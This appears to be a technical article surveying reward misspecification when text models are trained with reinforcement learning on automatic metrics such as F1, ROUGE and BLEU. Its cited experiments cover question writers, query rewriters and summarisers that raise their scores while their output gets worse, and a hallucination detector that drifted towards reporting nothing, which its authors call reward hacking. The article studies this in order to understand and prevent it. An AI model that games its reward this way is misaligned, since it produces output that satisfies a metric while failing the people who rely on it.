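Between BiDAF and XLNet, F1 and human-judged accuracy both rose by 13.4 points. Between XLNet and Luke, F1 rose by 0.8 points and exact match by 1.2, but human-judged accuracy rose by only 0.1, which is within the margin of error. The F1 reward raised the 2017 systems' scores by about as much as Luke's rose over XLNet's. The 2017 systems had more room to improve than XLNet did, so more of their gain may reflect better answers, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

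### How copying limits the ways to exploit F1

A model that copies one unbroken span can't change a year, swap a name or insert a "not". It can still select a wrong answer with high overlap if the passage contains one, as with "P is not equal to NP". It can also leave off a word at the start or end of the answer. If the reference is "not safe during pregnancy", the span "safe during pregnancy" means the opposite but still has an F1 of 0.86.

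Listing several candidates rarely pays, because the model has to copy everything that stands between them. Suppose two candidates of $r$ words each are equally likely to be the reference, share no words, and stand $g$ words apart. A span that covers both has $2r + g$ words and always contains the reference, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2r}{(2r+g)+r} = \frac{2r}{3r+g}$$

Marking one candidate scores 0.5 on average. The long span scores more only if the gap is shorter than a single candidate ($g < r$). In the Super Bowl passage, six words separate "Denver Broncos" from "Carolina Panthers" after normalisation removes "the", so a span covering both teams would score only 0.33. If the passage had read "Denver Broncos and Carolina Panthers", the span would have scored 0.57, and an unsure model would have got the highest expected F1 by marking both.

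Span models sometimes mark a span that contains several candidate answers. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (Fajcik, Jon and Smrz, 2020) studied models that choose the start and end of the span independently. One model, asked for the name of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, marked everything from "little boy" to "fat man", which scores about 0.24. It had found two plausible answers and combined the start of one with the end of the other.

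Fajcik and colleagues then trained the model to score each start and end as a pair instead of independently. In 200 questions on which the two versions differed, the independent version marked a span covering several candidate answers ten times, and the paired version never did. Averaged over ten training runs, the change raised exact match from 81.3 to 81.8 but lowered F1 from 88.7 to 88.5. One likely reason is that a span covering several candidates usually earns some F1, while a single wrong guess earns none.

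They trained these models on likelihood, so no reward had taught the models to list. DCN+ also predicts the start and end of its answer independently within each round, and F1 would have given it a little credit for the same mistake. The Reinforced Mnemonic Reader predicts the end after the start, which makes such mixtures less likely.

### What replaced span extraction

Both systems are now of historical interest, because language models that write their answers have largely replaced span models. Newer datasets also increasingly have free-form reference answers. *ChunkRank* (2026) compares the two kinds of system on the same question sets. Replacing a span model with the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 raised scores sharply and reduced the share of unanswered questions from 16–38% to 2–18%.

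Span extraction is still used where people want an answer in the source's own words. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a search system for research papers that returns only quoted passages, so it can't invent a claim. A small classifier that marks the relevant words reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best language model they tried.

Likelihood training and reinforcement learning now usually happen one after the other, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but some methods still add the two losses. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) weights the losses by how many of the model's own sampled answers to a question are correct, whereas the weights in DCN+ do not depend on correctness.

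F1 rewards have also been used to train language models that write out lists of spans, which need other safeguards because they are not limited to copying a single span from the source. *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to list the events in a text, along with who or what took part in them. When the reward combined F1 with a check on the output's format, the most common error was listing too much. *EAGER* then added rewards for using only words from the source, not exceeding the reference's number of items, covering all the items and keeping spans short. A model that can only copy one span meets the first two requirements automatically. With the added rewards, average F1 rose from 27.4 to 30.8 and the model listed thousands fewer surplus items, but it also missed more of the real ones.

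Rewarding correct empty lists can also teach a model to report too little. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained a model with GRPO to list the parts of a text that its source doesn't support. The reward was F1 over the marked characters, or 1 if both the model's list and the reference list were empty. During training, the model drifted towards reporting nothing, and its recall fell while its precision stayed high. Su and colleagues call this reward hacking.

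A small example shows how the reward can cause this. Suppose that for each text the model writes two empty lists and two guesses:

| Text | Scores of the empty lists | Scores of the guesses | Advantages of the empty lists | Advantages of the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| One unsupported part | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0 | −0.58, −0.58 | +1.73, −0.58 |

Averaged over the two texts, an empty list has an advantage of +0.21 and a guess has −0.21, even though each is the right choice for one text. Lowering the reward for a correct empty list wouldn't help. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.5 and 0 give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

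Su and colleagues instead halved the advantages on fully supported texts. In the example, this lowers the average for an empty list to −0.04. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised recall from 47.3 to 51.2 and F1 from 54.2 to 55.9, but lowered precision from 64.9 to 62.9. Likelihood training alone reached an F1 of 50.1. *SOPO* (2026), a later method for the same task, still gives an empty list the full reward when there is nothing to find.

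## Question writing rewarded by another model's F1

Some researchers train models to write questions, and use a span model like those in the last section as part of the reward. The fixed span model answers each new question, and the reward is the F1 between its answer and the intended one. Comparing the new question with a human-written one doesn't work well, because two good questions with the same answer may share few words. The reward measures only whether the span model finds the intended answer, though people also want the question to be clear and to fit the passage and that answer.

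### How the indirect reward works

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, used SQuAD in reverse. Their model received a passage $d$ and an answer $y^*$ from it, and had to write a question. After likelihood training on human questions, each reinforcement learning step went as follows:

1. The model writes a question $q$.
2. The answering model, whose weights stay fixed, reads $q$ and the passage and marks a span, $f(q, d)$.
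3. The training program computes the F1 of that span against $y^*$.
4. A REINFORCE update follows, with the recent average F1 as the baseline.

The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_q p_\theta(q \mid d, y^*)\; F_1\big(f(q, d),\, y^*\big)$$

Any two questions that lead the answering model to the same span earn the same reward, even if one is clear and the other is gibberish. Replacing F1 with exact match or a model judge wouldn't help, because the answer is correct and the fault lies in the question.

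The easiest way for the question-writing model to game this reward is to put the answer in the question. Yuan and colleagues expected this and stopped the model from copying the answer's words out of the passage. A later experiment in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this precaution was sensible. It used systems in which one model condenses search results and another answers from the condensed text. When the condensed text lacked the answer, starting it with a short note that contained the answer raised F1 in ten of twelve comparisons, by up to 9.7 points.

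The F1 reward had side effects even with the answer's words blocked. The table shows the answering model's F1 on each set of questions and the questions' perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Natural questions have low perplexity.

| Source of the questions | F1 of the answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 65.3 | 175.7 |
| With F1 reward | 74.2 | 300.9 |
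| With fluency reward (low perplexity) | 61.1 | 155.6 |
| With both rewards | 70.2 | 183.1 |
| People | 70.5 | 87.7 |

The model trained on F1 wrote questions that were easier for the answering model to answer than human-written ones, but their perplexity was more than three times as high. It often put the question word at the end, as in "the grainger market architecture was listed in 1954 by what?" Such a question looks like a sentence from the passage with a gap in it, so the answer is easy to find by matching the question to the passage. Yuan and colleagues suspected that their model was exploiting the answering model, but the paper includes no human ratings that could confirm or refute this.

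### Hosking and Riedel's test with human raters

Hosking and Riedel supplied the ratings in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* (2019). They built a question writer to the same design, trained it on likelihood, and fine-tuned copies of it on different rewards. One reward was the F1 of QANet, another span model, and a second was fluency, again measured by perplexity. The third was the probability that a question was human-written, as estimated by a discriminator, a model trained to tell generated questions from human ones. In an adversarial version, the discriminator kept learning alongside the question writer.

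The next table shows how each automatic score changed relative to the model without fine-tuning. BLEU measures overlap with the human question, and the last column is the change in the percentage of questions that fooled the discriminator. Lower is better for perplexity and negative log-likelihood (the loss on human test questions).

| Reward | F1 of the answers | Perplexity | BLEU | Negative log-likelihood | Fooled discriminator |
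|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +3.9 | +226 | −4.5 | +1.7 | +5.4 |
| Fluency | −3.7 | −13.4 | −1.9 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| F1 and fluency | +2.0 | −16.3 | −2.6 | −0.5 | +2.9 |
| Fixed discriminator | −2.1 | −9.4 | −1.8 | −0.8 | +2.5 |
| Adversarial discriminator | −2.5 | −1.0 | −2.7 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| F1, fluency and adversarial discriminator | +1.3 | −6.2 | −2.4 | +1.0 | +10.0 |

Every model improved on the scores it was trained on. To find out whether the questions had improved too, Hosking and Riedel asked three workers to rate 300 generated questions from 1 to 5, once for fluency and once for relevance to the passage and answer:

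| Source of the questions | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| F1 and fluency rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| F1, fluency and adversarial discriminator rewards | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| People | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Training on the combined F1 and fluency reward improved both answering F1 and perplexity, but people liked the questions less on both counts. This is reward misspecification, since the reward and the raters ranked the two models in opposite orders. The raters didn't see questions from the model trained on F1 alone, so the ratings can't show how much of the decline F1 caused. That model's perplexity rose sharply, which suggests that its questions would have scored even lower on fluency.

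### Why "who in anglicans ?" earns a reward

One test passage about the origins of the United Methodist Church names several founders, among them John Wesley and Charles Wesley, followed by the word "anglicans" in brackets. The human-written question is "who were two of the founders of the united methodist church ?" The model trained on F1 alone wrote "who in anglicans ?"

This is barely a question to a reader, but it gives a span model two useful clues, because "who" calls for a person's name and "anglicans" appears right beside the names of the Wesleys in the passage. QANet also has to mark a span for every input, so it can't reject a nonsensical question. Hosking and Riedel wrote that the question-writing model had learned to "simply point at the location of the answer".

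The model trained on the fluency reward alone also exploited its reward. It repeated "according to the writings of the church 's founders" in a loop, to which the language model evidently assigned a high probability. The model trained on both rewards wrote "who are the writings of the church 's founders ?", which has the form of an English question but wrongly uses "who" for writings. Combining the rewards prevented the most obvious failure of each but didn't make the question meaningful.

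Across all the rated questions, the F1 reward had a correlation of 0.439 with human relevance ratings, and the fluency reward had a correlation of 0.355 with human fluency ratings. Hosking and Riedel found that the rewards separated questions with the lowest human rating from the rest, but didn't clearly separate the higher ratings. Good questions usually score well, but unintelligible ones can too. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggested using the rewards to filter or rerank questions after the model has written them. That seems safer than training on the rewards, because a filter only chooses among questions the model already writes, whereas training can make a rare exploit common.

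### Why likelihood training did not prevent the exploit

Hosking and Riedel kept the likelihood loss on human questions throughout fine-tuning, as Yuan and colleagues had done. Combining a likelihood loss with an F1 reward worked in span extraction, where the reference answer also has the highest possible F1, so both push the model towards the same answer. In question writing, they can push it towards different texts. The answering model did better on Yuan and colleagues' generated questions than on human ones, so the F1 reward pushed the question-writing model away from the human questions that the likelihood loss trained it to write.

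The likelihood loss is also an unreliable sign of declining question quality, because a model can stay good at predicting human questions word by word while its own questions get worse. With the combined F1 and fluency reward, the negative log-likelihood of human questions fell slightly, by 0.5, even though people preferred the questions from before fine-tuning.

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, also kept the likelihood loss, but separated the effects of individual rewards by asking people to rate models trained on one reward at a time. Their answerability reward was the answering model's confidence in its chosen span. Unlike F1, it didn't compare the span with a reference answer, so the results apply only partly to F1 rewards.

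Training on this reward lowered the share of questions that people judged answerable from 0.67 to 0.46. Fluency and relevance ratings also fell. The share of "what year" questions in the model's output rose from 11.2% to 45.0%. Xie and colleagues attribute this shift to the answering model's training data, which contained many questions about dates and had probably made that model confident in answering them.

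A relevance reward did better. It came from a classifier trained to recognise questions that belonged to another document or had a name swapped, both common mistakes in question writing. Training on it raised rated answerability to 0.70 and fluency from 3.98 to 4.24 out of 5. Xie and colleagues found that this reward followed human ratings more closely than the others did, and they recommend checking for such agreement before training on a reward. The check is worthwhile and takes little effort, but a positive correlation doesn't guarantee a good reward, as Hosking and Riedel's result with a correlation of 0.439 shows.

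### Rewriting questions when only the answer matters

The same set-up looks much better if nobody has to read the questions. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, built an agent that rewrites a user's question and passes it to BiDAF, a span model. The agent's reward is the F1 of BiDAF's answer. The user sees only that answer, so a strange rewrite does no harm if the answer is correct.

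The questions were clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, stripped of common words and paired with snippets from Google results. Before reinforcement learning, Buck and colleagues trained the rewriter on translation and then on paraphrases. In its full form, the agent sends 20 rewrites to BiDAF, and a separate model selects one of the answers. These are the results on the test set:

| Input to BiDAF | EM | F1 |
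|---|---|---|
| Original clue | 28.6 | 34.6 |
| One rewrite, before F1 training | 24.8 | 31.0 |
| One rewrite, after F1 training | 30.6 | 36.8 |
| 20 rewrites and a selector, before F1 training | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| 20 rewrites and a selector, after F1 training | 38.7 | 45.6 |

Exact match rose with F1, which is good evidence that users would get more correct answers. Most of the full agent's advantage over the original clue came from asking 20 times and choosing well among the answers, since the paraphraser without F1 training already reached an F1 of 42.9 that way. Training on F1 added 2.7 points to that, and 5.8 points when the agent asked only once.

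At first, the rewriter often collapsed during training into producing the same meaningless question for every input. This still earned some reward, because BiDAF is strongly biased toward spans that look like answers and can sometimes pick the right one regardless of the question. Collapse is hard to escape because identical rewrites get identical scores, which give the rewriter no signal about how to improve.

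Buck and colleagues' remedy was to add an entropy term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim p_\theta}\big[F_1(f(q), y^*) - b\big] + \lambda H, \qquad H = -\sum_t \sum_w p_\theta(w \mid q_{<t}, q_0) \log p_\theta(w \mid q_{<t}, q_0)$$

Here $q_0$ is the original question, $q_{<t}$ is the rewrite so far, and $w$ runs over the vocabulary. The entropy $H$ is zero when the model is certain of every word and grows as the model spreads its probability over more words, so the term rewards the model for continuing to try alternatives. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the term usually prevented collapse. Too large a $\lambda$ can make the rewrites random.

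The trained agent's language was still odd. One clue, with common words removed, was "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". Before F1 training, the rewriter turned it into "Who influenced count wrote war?", and afterwards into "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" In a follow-up paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018), Buck and colleagues report that 99.8% of the trained agent's rewrites began with "What is name". They speculate that this is because nearly all the answers are names of some kind. Rewrites grew from 6.3 to 11.9 words on average and contained more repeated words.

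Some of these habits resemble old search-engine techniques, such as repeating an important word to give it more weight, or replacing a plural with a singular, which can match more of the text. Others, such as changing "dense" to "densey", seem to exploit BiDAF in particular, which can still use the altered word because it reads words letter by letter.

For example, one clue asks which state contains the Cleveland Peninsula. BiDAF selected a span of more than a hundred words beginning with "alaska" when given the stripped clue, and scored an F1 of 0.02. It selected only "alaska" and scored 1 when given the rewrite "What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state state?"

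### Attempts to keep the rewrites readable

The wording of a rewritten question matters if the user will see it, for instance to confirm that the system has understood the original. Chen, Yu and Wang (2021), in *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, wanted rewrites suitable for customers of an investment company. They first tried adding a fluency reward to Buck and colleagues' method and, separately, a penalty for repeated words. Neither improved on the original method's F1, and the penalty interfered with learning.

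They then changed the starting model to T5, a larger-scale pretrained language model, and trained it to paraphrase questions and repair badly formed ones before applying the F1 reward. They measured readability with a model trained on human judgements of whether a question is well formed, which gives scores from 0 to 1. T5's rewrites scored 0.79 before reinforcement learning and 0.11 after it, while those from Buck and colleagues' rewriter fell from 0.21 to 0.04. The better start left T5 with more readable questions, but the reward still removed most of the readability gained from the earlier training.

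T5 reached an F1 of about 0.37 on the development set, against 0.38 for the older rewriter, and learned almost three times as fast. With further training, its F1 fell on the development set but not on the training questions, and its rewrites became more repetitive. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the version with the highest development F1. This limited the damage but couldn't restore the lost fluency.

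Later rewriters send their questions to search engines and language models. In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) rewarded a small rewriter with a weighted sum of the final answer's exact match, its F1, and a bonus if the search results contained the reference answer, and also used a KL penalty. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) still trains a rewriter only on whether a fixed second model answers correctly, and instructs the rewriter not to solve the problem itself.

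A rewriter trained this way may work only with the system that supplied its reward. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) tested this, though its reward was based not on F1 but on the ranking of search results. On one search system, users' original queries scored 73.8 out of 100, and a rewriter trained for that system raised this to 82.1. Three rewriters trained for other systems scored 77.6, 42.3 and 41.3 on the same system, so two of them did far worse than the original queries.

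## Summarisation: what happens when ROUGE is optimised hard

A good summary can be worded in many ways, but most large news datasets have only one reference summary per article. Researchers still trained models to maximise overlap with that reference because they already evaluated summaries with ROUGE.

ROUGE applies the arithmetic of F1 to longer texts. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each comes in a precision, a recall and an F1 version. The F1 version of ROUGE-1 is the F1 of the earlier sections, apart from details of normalisation. Suppose the reference is "the minister resigned on Monday":

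| Summary | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday the minister resigned. | yes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| The minister resigned on Tuesday. | no | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

ROUGE-L ranks the wrong summary above the right one.

### Higher scores, less readable summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, rewarded a news summariser with ROUGE-L. They used CNN/Daily Mail, a dataset of about 287,000 training articles with reference summaries of about 50 words. They first trained the model on likelihood. From there they trained one copy on the reward alone, with the score of the model's greedy summary as the baseline, and another on a mixture of both losses:

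$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ml}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Here $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the likelihood loss. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
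| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst human ratings on both counts. The paper's abstract gives this model's ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and also reports good human ratings, but those ratings are for the mixed model.

One test article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary begins with two clear sentences and then breaks into fragments, ending "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It still has a higher ROUGE-1 score (50.00) than the likelihood-only summary (41.58) and the mixed one (44.00). Paulus and colleagues found that the reward-only model's most common fault was short, broken-off sentences near the end of its summaries.

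The formula for ROUGE-L suggests why stray words can pay. Let the summary have $a$ words, the reference $r$, and their longest common sequence $\ell$, so that the score is $F = 2\ell/(a+r)$. Suppose one more word at the end has a probability $q$ of extending the common sequence. The expected score rises if

$$\frac{2(\ell+q)}{a+r+1} > \frac{2\ell}{a+r} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{\ell}{a+r} = \frac{F}{2}$$

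This is the same threshold as for adding a candidate to a list of answers. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, a word is worth adding if it has a 20% chance of extending the match, and "in" or "and" may well be that likely to do so. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as a reward, but it was no better. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed model kept about 40% of the gain in ROUGE-L, and people rated it slightly above the likelihood-only model. This mixture probably worked better than the one in question writing because both losses favour the reference, as in span extraction. The likelihood loss has a weight of only 0.0016, but it always pushes the model in the same direction. The reward raises the probability of some sampled summaries and lowers that of others, so these updates partly cancel.

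Neither rating measured accuracy. The mixed model's summary of the Button article is readable, but it describes Button as someone's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article doesn't support.

### Translation gains that raters did not notice

A year earlier, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, had found a milder gap between score and quality. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they rewarded a close relative, GLEU, which counts shared sequences of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. They also kept a likelihood term. People then rated English-to-French translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6:

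| Translations | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system, with reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The reward raised BLEU by 0.81 but did not change the human rating. Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. The change from the older system to the neural one had raised the rating by 0.59 points and BLEU by 3.35. At that rate, the reward should have added about 0.14 to the rating, which a test of this size could have missed. Still, Wu and colleagues doubted the method enough after this result to leave the reward out of their experiments on Google's production data.

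BLEU can also fall while translations improve. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT, a score computed by a trained neural network, as the reward. BLEU for German-to-English translation fell from 30.21 to 28.94, but human judges found that the translations left out less of the meaning after training on BLEURT.

### Over-optimisation as a curve

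Paulus and colleagues compared one model trained with the reward and one trained without it, but researchers have to vary how hard they optimise a reward to see where it stops helping. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, varied this without further training. They drew $N$ summaries of a Reddit post from a likelihood-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters and kept the one with the highest ROUGE. People then compared it with the reference summary, written by the post's author. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for values of $N$ up to 2,048.

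They did the same with three reward models, networks trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer. Human preference for the summaries chosen using ROUGE peaked at a smaller $N$ than for those chosen using any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. Beyond that peak, the summaries got worse as ROUGE rose, and much faster than they did with the reward models.

The KL divergence from the introduction measures how far this selection moves the output from the starting model. Rank all the summaries the model could write by their score, and let $u$ be the fraction that score lower than a given one. For a single random summary, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its probability density is $Nu^{N-1}$. If no scores tie, the divergence is

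$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Stiennon and colleagues use this formula. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat:

| $N$ | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | 7.62 − 1.00 = 6.6 |

The peak for ROUGE therefore lies below 6.6 nats. Distance grows slowly with $N$, since going from 8 samples to 2,048 takes 256 times the computation and adds 5.4 nats. Reinforcement learning can go much further. In the same paper, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against a reward model until its scores correlated negatively with human preference. A reward model can therefore be over-optimised too, though it tolerated more optimisation than ROUGE did.

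Optimising ROUGE also limits how good a model's summaries can get. The reference itself has the highest possible ROUGE, so a model that optimised ROUGE perfectly would reproduce it, and people would prefer the model's summaries to the references only half the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human feedback instead, and people preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time.

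The ceiling is even lower for news, where the CNN/Daily Mail references are "highlights" from the news sites. Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave these references 5.54 out of 7 for quality, and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Part of the difference came from length, but the opening sentences still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for it. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which raters strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

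### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The effect of a KL penalty has an exact description. For one input, let $p_0$ be the starting model and $r(y)$ the reward of text $y$. Training with the penalty looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\Big]$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each of the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by their sum, $Z$, so that they add up to 1 again:

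$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

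The formula shows what happens to any two texts. Their odds under the starting model get multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. Take the garbled Button summary and the readable one from the mixed model, with ROUGE-1 scores of 0.50 and 0.44 as their rewards. Suppose the starting model is a thousand times more likely to write the readable one:

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{0.06/\beta}$ | Odds of garbled to readable |
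|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 1 to 301 |
| 0.01 | 403 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 0.005 | 162,755 | 163 to 1 |

As $\beta$ falls, the garbled summary goes from being rare to being the usual output, and the change is abrupt because $\beta$ sits in the exponent. Stiennon and colleagues saw a steep effect when they trained against a reward model. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 took the policy from 3.8 nats to 9.4 and then to 19.0.

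The penalty doesn't help when a bad summary is as fluent as a good one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either summary about the minister, and the reward is ROUGE-L. The summary with the wrong day scores 0.2 higher, so the odds in its favour are 7.4 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and still 1.2 to 1 at $\beta = 1$. No value of $\beta$ makes the correct summary more likely than the wrong one, because the penalty doesn't depend on which day is correct.

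The same formula also predicts the shape of the over-optimisation curve. Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of a text. Differentiating its average under $p^*$ with respect to $1/\beta$, the strength of the optimisation, gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}_{p^*}(q, r)$$

If we replace $q$ with the reward, the right-hand side becomes a variance, which can't be negative, so reducing $\beta$ never lowers the average reward at the optimum. As $\beta$ shrinks, average true quality rises only while it has a positive covariance with the reward among the texts the optimised model writes. It peaks when the covariance reaches zero and falls once the covariance is negative.

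The reward therefore needs to track quality at the current stage of training, and how well it does so can change. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human raters on about 57% of pairs of summaries from their likelihood-trained models. On pairs from the model trained on human feedback, agreement was about 50%, no better than chance, so a ROUGE reward would have done little to improve that model.

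### Weak correlations, and a case where ROUGE helped

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured how well ROUGE tracks quality before any such training. They used human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Four of the five came from different systems, two of which were models by Paulus and colleagues, and the fifth was the reference summary.

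The rank correlation between ROUGE scores and human ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Böhm and colleagues called a summary good if it had a high average rating and was among the top two for its article. Only 39% to 41% of the summaries classed as good by ROUGE met this standard. Ties aside, at most two in five summaries could meet it, so picking at random might have done nearly as well. Like F1, ROUGE is more reliable as an average over many texts than as a score for a single one.

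Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on these ratings, which reached a correlation of 0.51, and compared it with ROUGE as a reward. The summariser in this test picks sentences from the article and rewrites them, and the reward trained only the picking. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
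| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

Repetition was part of the problem. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained system contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other system. The sample is small, but Böhm and colleagues report that the difference in ratings is statistically significant.

The best evidence in favour of ROUGE comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation*. Their method starts from a summary that a model has already written, masks 40% of its words, and has the model fill all the gaps at once. It does this up to 64 times per summary, and the versions with above-average ROUGE become more likely. They applied it to BART, a pretrained model with 406 million parameters, and kept the likelihood loss throughout. For summaries of chat conversations,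 three people rated 50 examples from −1 to 1:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 53.09 | 49.02 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE reward, ordinary sampling | 54.10 | 49.58 | 0.57 |
| ROUGE reward, masked words | 54.27 | 50.57 | 0.63 |

Here ROUGE and human ratings rose together under both ways of sampling. The pressure on the score was fairly light, since ROUGE-1 rose by 1.2 points, compared with 2.9 for Paulus and colleagues' reward-only model. The likelihood loss and the better starting model probably helped as well. Training may have stopped on the rising side of the curve. Chen and colleagues got a larger gain on CNN/Daily Mail, from 45.10 to 48.54 in ROUGE-1, but their human ratings don't cover those summaries. The rise from 0.52 to 0.63 is encouraging but not conclusive, because it is based on 50 examples and given without a margin of error.

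### ROUGE rewards with newer models

These experiments are now mostly history, since their models were far weaker than today's. The closest recent test comes from Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They used GRPO with a ROUGE-L reward on two small Qwen2.5 chat models. The task was to answer open-ended questions and instructions, with references of 185 words on average, so the results apply only indirectly to summaries. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and for the larger model, four of the paper's authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them:

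| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 3.21 | – |
| 1.5 billion, ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | – |
| 3 billion, before training | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| 3 billion, ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| 3 billion, likelihood training on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 |

GPT-4 judged the answers worse after ROUGE training, especially the smaller model's, while people judged the larger model's answers about as good as before. The share of repeated word pairs in the larger model's answers rose from 4.7% to 8.6%. No answer as broken as the Button summary turned up, but training had hardly optimised the reward, since ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 over the whole run.

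Li and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L varied too little to provide a useful signal. GRPO makes this worse because it rescales scores within each group, so four answers scoring 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23 get the same advantages as four scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Small accidental differences in wording can then cause updates as large as those from real differences in quality.

Likelihood training did far worse than the ROUGE reward here, although it had helped Paulus and colleagues' summariser. Li and colleagues blame the references, many of which are casual and sometimes wrong answers from Reddit. A likelihood loss can teach a model to write well only if the references are well written.

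Replacing ROUGE with a learned reward gave mixed results. Using PrefBERT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on human ratings, as the reward raised the share of answers that people rated 4 or higher from 38% to 51%, compared with 42% for ROUGE-L. Training the 3-billion-parameter model with a larger, general-purpose reward model led to answers averaging 710 words. GPT-4 rated those answers 3.99, the highest of any trained model, but people rated them 2.55, below the 3.21 from before training.

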